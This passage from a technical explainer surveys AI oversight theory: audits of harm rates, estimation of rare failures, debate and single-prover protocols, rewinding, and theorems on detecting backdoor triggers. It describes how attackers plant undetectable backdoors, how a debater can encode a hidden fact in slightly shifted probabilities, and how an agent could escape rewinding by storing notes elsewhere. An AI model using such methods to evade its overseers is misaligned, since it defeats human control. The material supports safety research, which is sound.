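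In general, let g be the gap between the error the auditor will tolerate in the claim and the error the auditor wants to catch. The owner makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that these orders are the best possible. Their protocols also work when the owner and auditor honestly disagree about what counts as harmful, provided that g is more than twice their average disagreement.

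The auditor still has to obtain the inputs. If they come from real users, the auditor needs about 1/g² fresh ones, however much it interacts with the owner, unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. Synthetic inputs are easier to obtain, and a public lottery draw could select them so that many auditors could rely on the same evaluations by the owner. But the certificate then covers only the synthetic inputs. If some events are up to three percentage points more likely on real inputs than on synthetic ones, a certified harm rate of 2% could be 5% in use.

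Even a certificate based on real inputs describes only an average for a fixed model. You can't tell from a certified harm rate of 2% whether a particular output is harmful. If a backdoor trigger appears in one input in a billion, it changes the average by at most one part in a billion, which an audit with a gap of 1% can't detect. Freivalds' test, by contrast, gives a guarantee about the particular matrix product it checks.

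### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low probability estimation is an attempt to measure failures too rare for an audit to catch. The estimator receives a model, a formal description of the inputs and a precise test for the bad output. It has to estimate how often a random input produces that output, even when the probability is too small to measure by sampling.

In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Using this structure reduces the number of runs needed from 10^18 to about three million. However, this requires knowing that the catastrophe test is positive only when all three conditions hold, and knowing from the structure of the model and its inputs that the conditions are independent. If they aren't, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if a single cause triggered all three, the true probability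 would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

In a hypothetical example from Hilton, three neurons in a network each detect one detail of a document, such as the president's name, and the model misbehaves only if all three activate. An estimator could find that combination in the weights even if nobody could write a document that activates all three.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "bad output" was a chosen token, a word or piece of a word, appearing as the model's top prediction. They drew inputs from eight distributions, choosing each token independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could make only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary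 sampling to give useful estimates.

The best methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, sampled those more often, and then corrected for the oversampling. If a method samples an input 1,000 times more often than it would normally occur, each hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. Importance sampling doesn't require an account of how the model works, but it does require the exact probability of each input and, in these experiments, gradients from the model, which show how changing an input token affects the output.

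Another method used the activations just before the output. It split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in such methods because a search can fail completely. For example, no feasible search finds an input that the SHA-256 hash function, a standard scrambling procedure, turns into a particular output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

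*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an overseer wouldn't have.

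Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages, since nine successive one-in-ten steps, for example, make one in a billion. It moves through the space of activations, guided by a fitted model of which activations are typical. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An overseer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

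These experiments are still far from the failures that worry people. A developer who feared one particular token could filter it out, but a harmful plan may unfold over thousands of tokens and several interactions with the outside world.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC thinks knowledge of a network's structure should always be able to replace sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that every network architecture has a suitable estimator, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights. Given the weights and the explanation, the estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same running time. ARC hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

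The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC hasn't formally defined. ARC's working rule is that the estimator must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would suggest that its average output is close to 1. If a mechanistic estimator's explanation implies an average of 0, the estimator corrects its estimate for those 100 inputs only, until there is a structural reason to expect the same output on others. The rule is meant to protect against models that training has made look good on tests.

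As first stated, the principle allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer, so ARC now requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The argument for the principle is that if a network's average differs from a simple prediction by more than chance allows, something in its structure must be responsible, and an explanation could point to it. But even if an explanation exists, there may be no practical way to find it. Hilton's example is a backdoor, which an estimator might be unable to find efficiently unless someone points it out. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using no more than about as much compute as the training.

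Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### Results on random networks

ARC has started with networks whose weights are random. These networks have no learned structure, so the estimator needs all the weights but no explanation. In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several simpler mathematical problems, such as estimating what fraction of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions.

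The 2026 paper covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed activation function to each number. The estimator starts with statistics that describe the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. Tracking more complicated statistics takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate in wide networks. For networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

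In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked the most complicated statistics tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code does less well in running time.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with four hidden layers, giving it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, about 100 times lower than 5,695 samples could usefully measure.

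Network depth remains a problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened a contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, the contest platform, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Trained networks are harder because the estimator must account for what training put into the weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training and turn it into explanations. In ARC's 2026 account of the programme, one of its researchers wrote that ARC doesn't yet fully understand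 any non-trivial case of this.

Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often its users ask for homework help, or what real inputs look like more generally. ARC accepts ordinary sampling for estimating this, because nothing has optimised users' questions to fool the model's overseers, whereas training may have shaped the model itself to look good to them.

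## Proof systems for tasks that rest on human judgment

Nobody has written a formal specification of a good contract, but a lawyer can usually tell whether one clause is acceptable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a proof system for tasks like this. It models a task as a long computation that follows fixed instructions, except that at some steps people answer a yes-or-no question and the computation continues with their answer.

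One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse the rest with a particular statistical method. A computer can do most of this, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment. Complexity theorists call a source of such answers an oracle, meaning that a computation can consult it but nobody can inspect how it works. Search engines and sensors can also be oracles.

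In this model, the right answer is whatever the instructions would produce if people answered every question along the way. A long review might need thousands of human answers, and the overseer wants to check the result with only a few.

### Why the classical theorem fails

A theorem about proof systems relativizes if it stays true when the prover and the verifier can both consult the same oracle, no matter which oracle it is. Shamir's 1992 theorem on interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativize. It covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

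Shamir's protocol turns the computation into polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with logic on 0 and 1, but they also have values at other numbers. For example, xy is 15 when x = 3 and y = 5. The verifier tests the prover's claims at random points in this larger range, because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. This step fails with a human oracle. People can say whether a study is flawed, which gives a 1 or a 0, but the protocol would also need their answer for a study whose description, written in bits, has a 3 where a 0 or 1 should be, and no such study exists.

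No other single-prover protocol works for every task either. Suppose a prover claims that lawyers would accept all 10,000 clauses of a contract, and one clause is bad. Spot checks would probably miss it, as they would a single malicious line in a long code change, and a dishonest prover won't point it out. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved the general obstacle in 2025, and Chen, Kalai and Xi describe it in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). If the output depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check every one.

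### Debate

If a second model were rewarded for finding the bad clause, it could point to it, and a lawyer would need to read only that clause. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game like this in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks one model as the winner, and the other loses.

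The game works because the two models can narrow a large dispute down to a small one. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose one model, the claimant, says there are 26. It has to split the range in two and give a count for each half. The counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong, and the other model, the challenger, picks a wrong one to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left:

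| Range in dispute | Claimed count | Claimant's split | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 26 | 15 in 1–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 1 in 91, 0 in 92–93 | 91 |

The judge checks the additions and then tests whether 91 is prime. 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime and the challenger wins. A claimant that said 25 and gave true counts throughout could not lose, because the challenger would have no wrong count to dispute. For numbers up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough.

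The same process can narrow a dispute to a question for a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one model writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle that by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

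Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play by two debating models leads to the right answer. The proof uses no algebra. The models choose the path to the final step, and the judge evaluates only that step, querying the oracle if necessary, so the theorem relativizes.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, because an honest model might need an enormous amount of computation to find its best move. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where this holds.

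They meant debate mainly as a way to train models, which could then answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running debates when the model is in use, but without people. The overseer would trust the claimant's output unless the challenger pointed out a flaw. People would make judgments only during training, and catching a bad output would depend on how well the challenger had learned to predict those judgments.

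### Debate with limited computing power

In the 2023 paper's doubly-efficient debate, the honest model no longer needs unlimited computation. It needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs far less, even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power.

The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The claimant carries out all T steps of the computation and writes down the result of each. The challenger either accepts this transcript or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Each model, if honest, needs time of order T log T, while the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. For a contract, a person would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

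The protocol uses cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a model that can't communicate with each other. With language models, this only requires removing the earlier messages from a copy's context. Without cross-examination, the number of human judgments is still constant, but the judge's running time grows with the memory the computation uses.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human answer as random. In the caffeine review, the claimant might drop a study and report a 75% probability that a person would find it clearly flawed. If the challenger objects, human raters judge the study, and the claimant wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

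Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem for random answers requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that changing the probability of each human answer by at most some amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K times that amount. If K is 2 and every human answer becomes up to one percentage point more or less likely, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than two points. When the computation meets this condition, the claimant wins with probability at least 3/5 if the true answer is yes and at most 2/5 if it is no, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

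The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, the number of steps in the computation. For some computations K is proportional to T, and the protocol saves no human effort.

A constant number of judgments can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge draws about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step when K is 1. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgments grows, but a practical protocol would need much better constants.

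*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many bits the judge must read. It studies circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger gives the number of one gate that it says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. In any debate about a function that depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, so the number can't fall much further. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

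### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest challenger can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest claimant says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If one claim in ten is false at each step, a challenger that guesses will pick the false claim six times in a row only once in a million debates.

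The judge can't resolve this by trusting a challenger who insists there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the claimant write out the complete argument in steps that people could judge. The honest challenger can then check every step with a reasonable amount of computation. But this gives up much of debate's appeal. The author of the code change would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

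### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the narrowing but no longer requires the second model to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
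3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the earlier one, the prover gains in proportion to the gap if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

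In the example of the secret primes, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. On these estimates, the number is certainly not prime, although each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. A prover that can't find the factor will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so it gains very little.

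The main theorem assumes that the honest prover can answer every subclaim its argument could lead to. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times that bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 out of 60 studies do, reversing 10 of them removes the majority. When those 10 are chosen at random, each supporting study has only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims is much less stable. If one subclaim chosen at random is false, each has only a 1/q chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = q. Mathematical proofs work this way, as does the claim that every clause of a contract is acceptable.

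Under these assumptions, whatever the estimator does, an honest prover earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times its share of correct answers, plus a small error. A prover may lose with a correct but unstable argument, but this limit doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't gain by making its arguments unstable.

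Each debate needs human judgment on only one small piece, but training takes many debates. It takes on the order of ρ^d debates for the reward to give a useful signal, compared with q^d for the older kind of debate. With d = 6 levels, q = 10 subclaims per level and ρ = 2, that is 64 debates instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

The estimator needs a lot of computation to do this. In the proof, its size grows with 2^(3q), a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which would take far too much computation to obtain. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the estimator would have to be found by training. UK AISI's open problems include reducing the computation the estimator needs and restoring the counterarguments that this protocol leaves out.

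The theorem's original definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 version. The guarantee holds only on average over questions. It creates a training incentive to answer correctly, but the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

### One prover and a robust task

Debate needs a second model that is about as capable as the first and argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) point out that this may be unrealistic and show when one untrusted prover is enough.

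Their main condition is that the task is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. A majority verdict with a clear margin is robust, unlike the contract with one bad clause. If people would judge that 4,000 of 6,000 studies don't support a drug, a prover that claims a majority do has to misreport more than 1,000 judgments, which is over a sixth of the total. Checking 17 judgments at random then has a more than 95% chance of finding a false one, however many studies there are.

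The prover must not be able to change its reported judgments after it learns which ones the overseer will check. The overseer also needs to know that the reported judgments lead to the claimed result, and that the questions were the ones the instructions called for. In the simplest such protocol, the prover publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full list of questions and answers, then proves by ordinary interactive methods that the list leads to the claimed output. These methods work because the list has replaced the oracle, so this part of the computation is fully specified. The overseer then opens random entries and puts those questions to people.

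Chen and colleagues prove four versions of the result, with different costs in human judgments:

| Condition | Provers covered | Oracle questions |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on earlier answers | all | of order σ/ε |
| ε-robust, questions in d successive levels | all | of order σd/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| ε-robust | those that can't break the cryptography | of order 1/ε |
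| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | those that can't break the cryptography | 1 |

In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−σ. The result in the last row does not require robustness, but it does require the oracle to have a precise algebraic form. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can be.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural condition when people are the oracle. People make mistakes, so a result that a few changed answers could overturn doesn't mean much. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people or rephrasing the question. These methods help with random mistakes, but they don't make an error in one essential clause any less serious.

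### Rewinding the prover

An overseer that runs the model on its own computers can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different question. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no record of it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in place of the cryptographic commitment.

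The theorem also covers ε-robust computations. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. Repeating the protocol makes the error as small as the overseer likes. The verifier needs on the order of 1/ε oracle answers. The honest prover's running time is roughly proportional to the size of the original computation. After the verifier has read the description of the computation once, its running time depends on ε and the lengths of the input and output, but hardly at all on the computation's length.

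Guan and colleagues see the absence of cryptography as an advantage, because AI has begun to undermine long-standing assumptions about which problems are hard.

The protocol was tested on computations that consulted an oracle between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, with an error bound below one in a trillion. On the largest computation, the verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly. The oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels, so the test measured the protocol's efficiency but not how well it works with people.

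The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind. A chatbot without outside tools is easy to restore, but an agent with internet access could save a note on another computer.

### Correct verdicts that carry something else

A debate can reach the right verdict and still serve a debater's hidden purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The claimant proves that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

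In the 2023 protocol for random human answers, the claimant reports a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small errors. A claimant that knows a hidden yes-or-no fact can raise every reported probability by a tiny amount Δ if the fact is true, and lower it by Δ if it is false.

Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(2,400K), the claimant's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives a "yes". They also prove that, if no step is nearly certain to go one way, the information the transcript carries about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. With K = 1 and Δ near its limit, the transcript reveals a substantial amount after roughly six million steps, though the theorem does not give the exact constant.

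The disclosure can happen without a false verdict, and each report is accurate enough for the judge to accept. Human judgments on individual steps therefore don't prevent the disclosure, however many the judge collects.

As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to a persistent shift in the claimant's reports over the last W steps. They prove that an honest claimant with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a claimant that shifts its reports by 1/(150K√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. With a window of 10,000 steps, the detectable shift is 100 times smaller than with a window of one step. But the judge needs human answers for all 10,000 steps, and a smaller shift may still go undetected. The check also covers only this one pattern, and a debater could choose among true arguments in many other ways.

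### What the oracle has to get right

All of these protocols take the oracle's answers as the standard of correctness. If most lawyers would wrongly accept a clause, a claimant that calls it acceptable wins the debate. The protocols for random answers handle disagreement between people but not a mistake that most people share. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

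Robust tasks have some protection, since a few human mistakes affect the output no more than a few false reports do. But people's mistakes may not be spread evenly, and a model that writes both the plan and the argument for it influences which questions people have to answer. It could favour questions they tend to get wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else an overall case for a system's safety would need, including assumptions about how developers train and deploy the models.

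The task also has to break into pieces that a person can judge. If two clauses are acceptable alone but contradict each other, a challenger can still point to the pair, although a contract of 10,000 clauses has about 50 million pairs. If the contract is unfair only through the combined effect of hundreds of clauses, no small piece shows the problem, so somebody has to find an argument that links the whole to steps a person can check. A very capable model may reach correct conclusions for which no such argument of reasonable length exists. Doubly-efficient debate can't confirm those conclusions, even if both models reach them.

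## Theorems on recognising the one input that triggers bad behaviour

Debates and interactive proofs test the claims in an answer. An overseer who can't test those claims may still want to know whether the model would have given the same answer before someone tampered with it. In a 2025 theoretical computer science conference paper, Christiano and colleagues modelled this question as a game between an attacker and a defender, and proved when the defender can win.

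### The game

A spam filter outputs 1 for spam and 0 for other email. An attacker wants to alter the filter so that it gets one particular email wrong and otherwise behaves almost exactly as before. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the original function f and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f*. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
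4. A coin flip decides what the defender gets, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or flags.

Both functions must come from a fixed class, such as all decision trees below a certain size. The defender has a complete description of the function it receives and can run it on any number of random inputs. But it never sees the other function, so it can't compare the two. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

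Guessing wins half the time. For a given ε, a class of functions is defendable with 99% confidence if some method wins at least 99% of games against every attacker.

The functions output a single bit. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a minor restriction, because a defender could read a language model's output one bit at a time.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

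If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not detect it in general. The attacker would find two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one of them the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the altered one.

Drawing the trigger at random doesn't help if the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that output 1 on one input and 0 on all others. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,024, all equally likely, and the trigger drawn is 300. The attacker then chooses an original function that outputs 1 only on 300 and an altered version that outputs 1 only on another random number, say 817. The two functions disagree only on 300 and 817.

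The defender sees a function that singles out one random number, along with an unrelated random input. The pair is of exactly the same kind whether the coin flip selects the original or the altered function, so no method can beat guessing. The attacker has in effect removed an oddity from the original instead of adding one.

With the moves in the proper order, the attacker must commit to the original function before an input is drawn at random. Suppose the original singles out 817 and the input drawn is 300. The original outputs 0 on 300, so the altered function must output 1 there, and the only function in the class that does so is the one that singles out 300. The defender can therefore flag every input on which the function outputs 1. This fails only when the input drawn is the number that the original singles out, so the defender loses about one game in a thousand.

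### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

A range rule outputs 1 for ages within some range and 0 for ages outside it. A range can include both 30 and 50, neither, or either one alone, so range rules can label these two ages in all four possible ways. But no range includes 30 and 50 and leaves out 40, and the same is true of the middle age in any set of three, so the VC dimension of range rules is 2. The functions that output 1 on exactly one number have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

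A class with VC dimension 100 contains a function for each of the 2^100 possible labellings of some set of 100 inputs. You can't infer a function's answer on one of these inputs from its answers on the other 99, which is why more flexible classes take more examples to learn. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

The main theorem is about defenders with unlimited computing power. If d is the VC dimension, such a defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. An attacker can limit every method's win probability to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger. So the defender can almost always win if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

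With d = 100 and ε at one in a million, the defender wins at least 99.85% of games. If ε is 1%, an attacker can hold the defender to 50.5%. The attacker makes almost all inputs come from a set that the class can label in every way, picks the original labelling at random, and then changes only the trigger's label. The result is another random labelling, so it looks no more suspicious than the original.

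### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defender wants to know what the original function would have output on the suspect input. It has only a modified function, which agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. A new function learned from the modified function's outputs on a random sample of inputs will therefore probably resemble the original.

The sample has to be the right size. If it is too small, the defender learns the function badly. If it is too large, it will probably include an input on which the attacker changed the answer, and the defender may learn the change as well. For d = 100 and ε at one in a million, the published proof uses these steps:

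1. Draw 200,000 random inputs and record the suspect function's answers.
2. Learn from these answers and predict the answer to the suspect input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, say 4,000 times, and take the majority prediction.
4. Flag the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's own answer.

Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer. With 4,000 samples, the chance that a quarter or more of them include one is below one in 400 million. The remaining errors are ordinary learning errors. A prediction from a clean sample is wrong on at most one input in 2,000 on average, but most of the 4,000 predictions could be wrong on the same input, and voting doesn't correct that. Allowing for this, the defender wrongly flags at most 0.1% of innocent inputs and misses at most 0.2% of triggers. The game presents each case half the time, which gives the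 99.85% above.

An overseer would rarely see as many triggers as ordinary inputs. If one real input in a million were a trigger, a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every trigger.

In terms of the kinds of understanding discussed at the start, relearning is a prediction strategy and nothing more.

Christiano and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker bound for a method that doesn't relearn the function. The defender picks only one random function close to the suspect one and compares their answers on the suspect input. The more a function disagrees with the suspect one, the less likely it is to be picked, with the probability falling exponentially. For a neural network, a rough version might make small random changes to the existing weights, which could take much less compute than training thousands of replacements.

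### Defence when computing power is limited

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it has no direct use. A realistic defender must run in polynomial time, and in the theory such a defender needs to succeed only when ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial.

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it in the procedure above to defend the class efficiently. Christiano and colleagues use a huge collection of random functions to show that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. No efficient algorithm can learn one of these functions, because its values on some inputs don't help predict its values on the rest. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can never find an altered version in the collection that is close enough to the original, and the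 defender wins by accepting every input.

That result shows fairly little, so an extended example gives each function one exception, written openly in its description. The attacker can now always alter a function by making the trigger the exception. The defender still can't learn the function, but it doesn't need to, because it can read the description and check whether the suspect input is listed.

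These functions are artificial, and the proof for the quickly computable versions assumes access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions could replace it. They left open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and suggested circuits with few layers as a candidate.

### Counting a decision tree's questions

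The defence for decision trees is the clearest case in which partial understanding is enough. Each question in the tree reads one bit of the input, and the last answer leads to a leaf, an endpoint that gives the output. The defender looks only at the depth of the leaf that the suspect input reaches, which is the number of different bits the tree read on the way.

In one example, trees with at most 1,000 leaves read 40-bit inputs. All of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs are equally likely. The attacker may change the answer on fewer than one in 10 billion of them, or at most 109 inputs. The defender flags any input whose leaf has a depth of 17 or more.

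False alarms are rare. Each question halves the share of inputs that continue down a path, so a leaf at depth 17 receives one input in 131,072, and deeper leaves receive fewer. The tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so those at depth 17 or more together receive less than 0.8% of inputs.

Misses are rare for a related reason. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker had committed to the original tree, so in that tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less. It escapes the flag only if the altered tree also sends it to a leaf at depth 16 or less. In that case, the two trees together read at most 32 of the trigger's 40 bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, where the trees give opposite answers. At least 8 bits are free to vary, so the trees disagree on at least 256 inputs, which is more than the 109 the attacker is allowed.

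If an attacker changes very few answers, the trigger must therefore pass through many questions in the tree, and the defender can count them. In general, for trees with at most s leaves and a tolerated error of δ, the defender flags an input when 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s, where depth is the number of questions the input passes through. This works if ε is below δ²/s². The worked example uses s = 1,000 and δ = 1%.

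The check takes about as long as running the tree once, so it can't work by learning the tree. Any algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples would need many examples, and Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient one.

The proof assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed. In a decision tree for medical patients, twenty questions that nearly everyone answers the same way would lead most patients to a deep leaf, and counting questions would flag them all. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that divide their inputs into regions, perhaps even for less uniform inputs, but they haven't proved it.

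A defence is mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer, as this one does. It does not extend in the obvious way to formulas made of AND and OR gates, which would be to flag an input if some gate receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the altered formula gives a different output only on the trigger, the input whose bits are all 1 except the last. Every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger.

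The altered formula has a simpler equivalent, "either the last two bits are 1, or all the bits before the last are 1". For 40-bit inputs, the second condition holds about once in 550 billion inputs, and a defender watching for it would catch the trigger immediately. So a mechanistic defence for formulas may have to rewrite them first. Nobody has published a general method for finding the right rewriting.

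### Circuits that defeat every efficient defender

Polynomial-size circuits can express any computation a computer can do in reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for these circuits. Even if the attacker changes the answer on only one input, a polynomial-time defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited time would win nearly every game against the same attacker, because a change to one input is tiny compared with 1/VC. The function's description therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, but extracting that information would take too much computation. The white-box access that made decision trees easy to defend doesn't help an efficient defender here.

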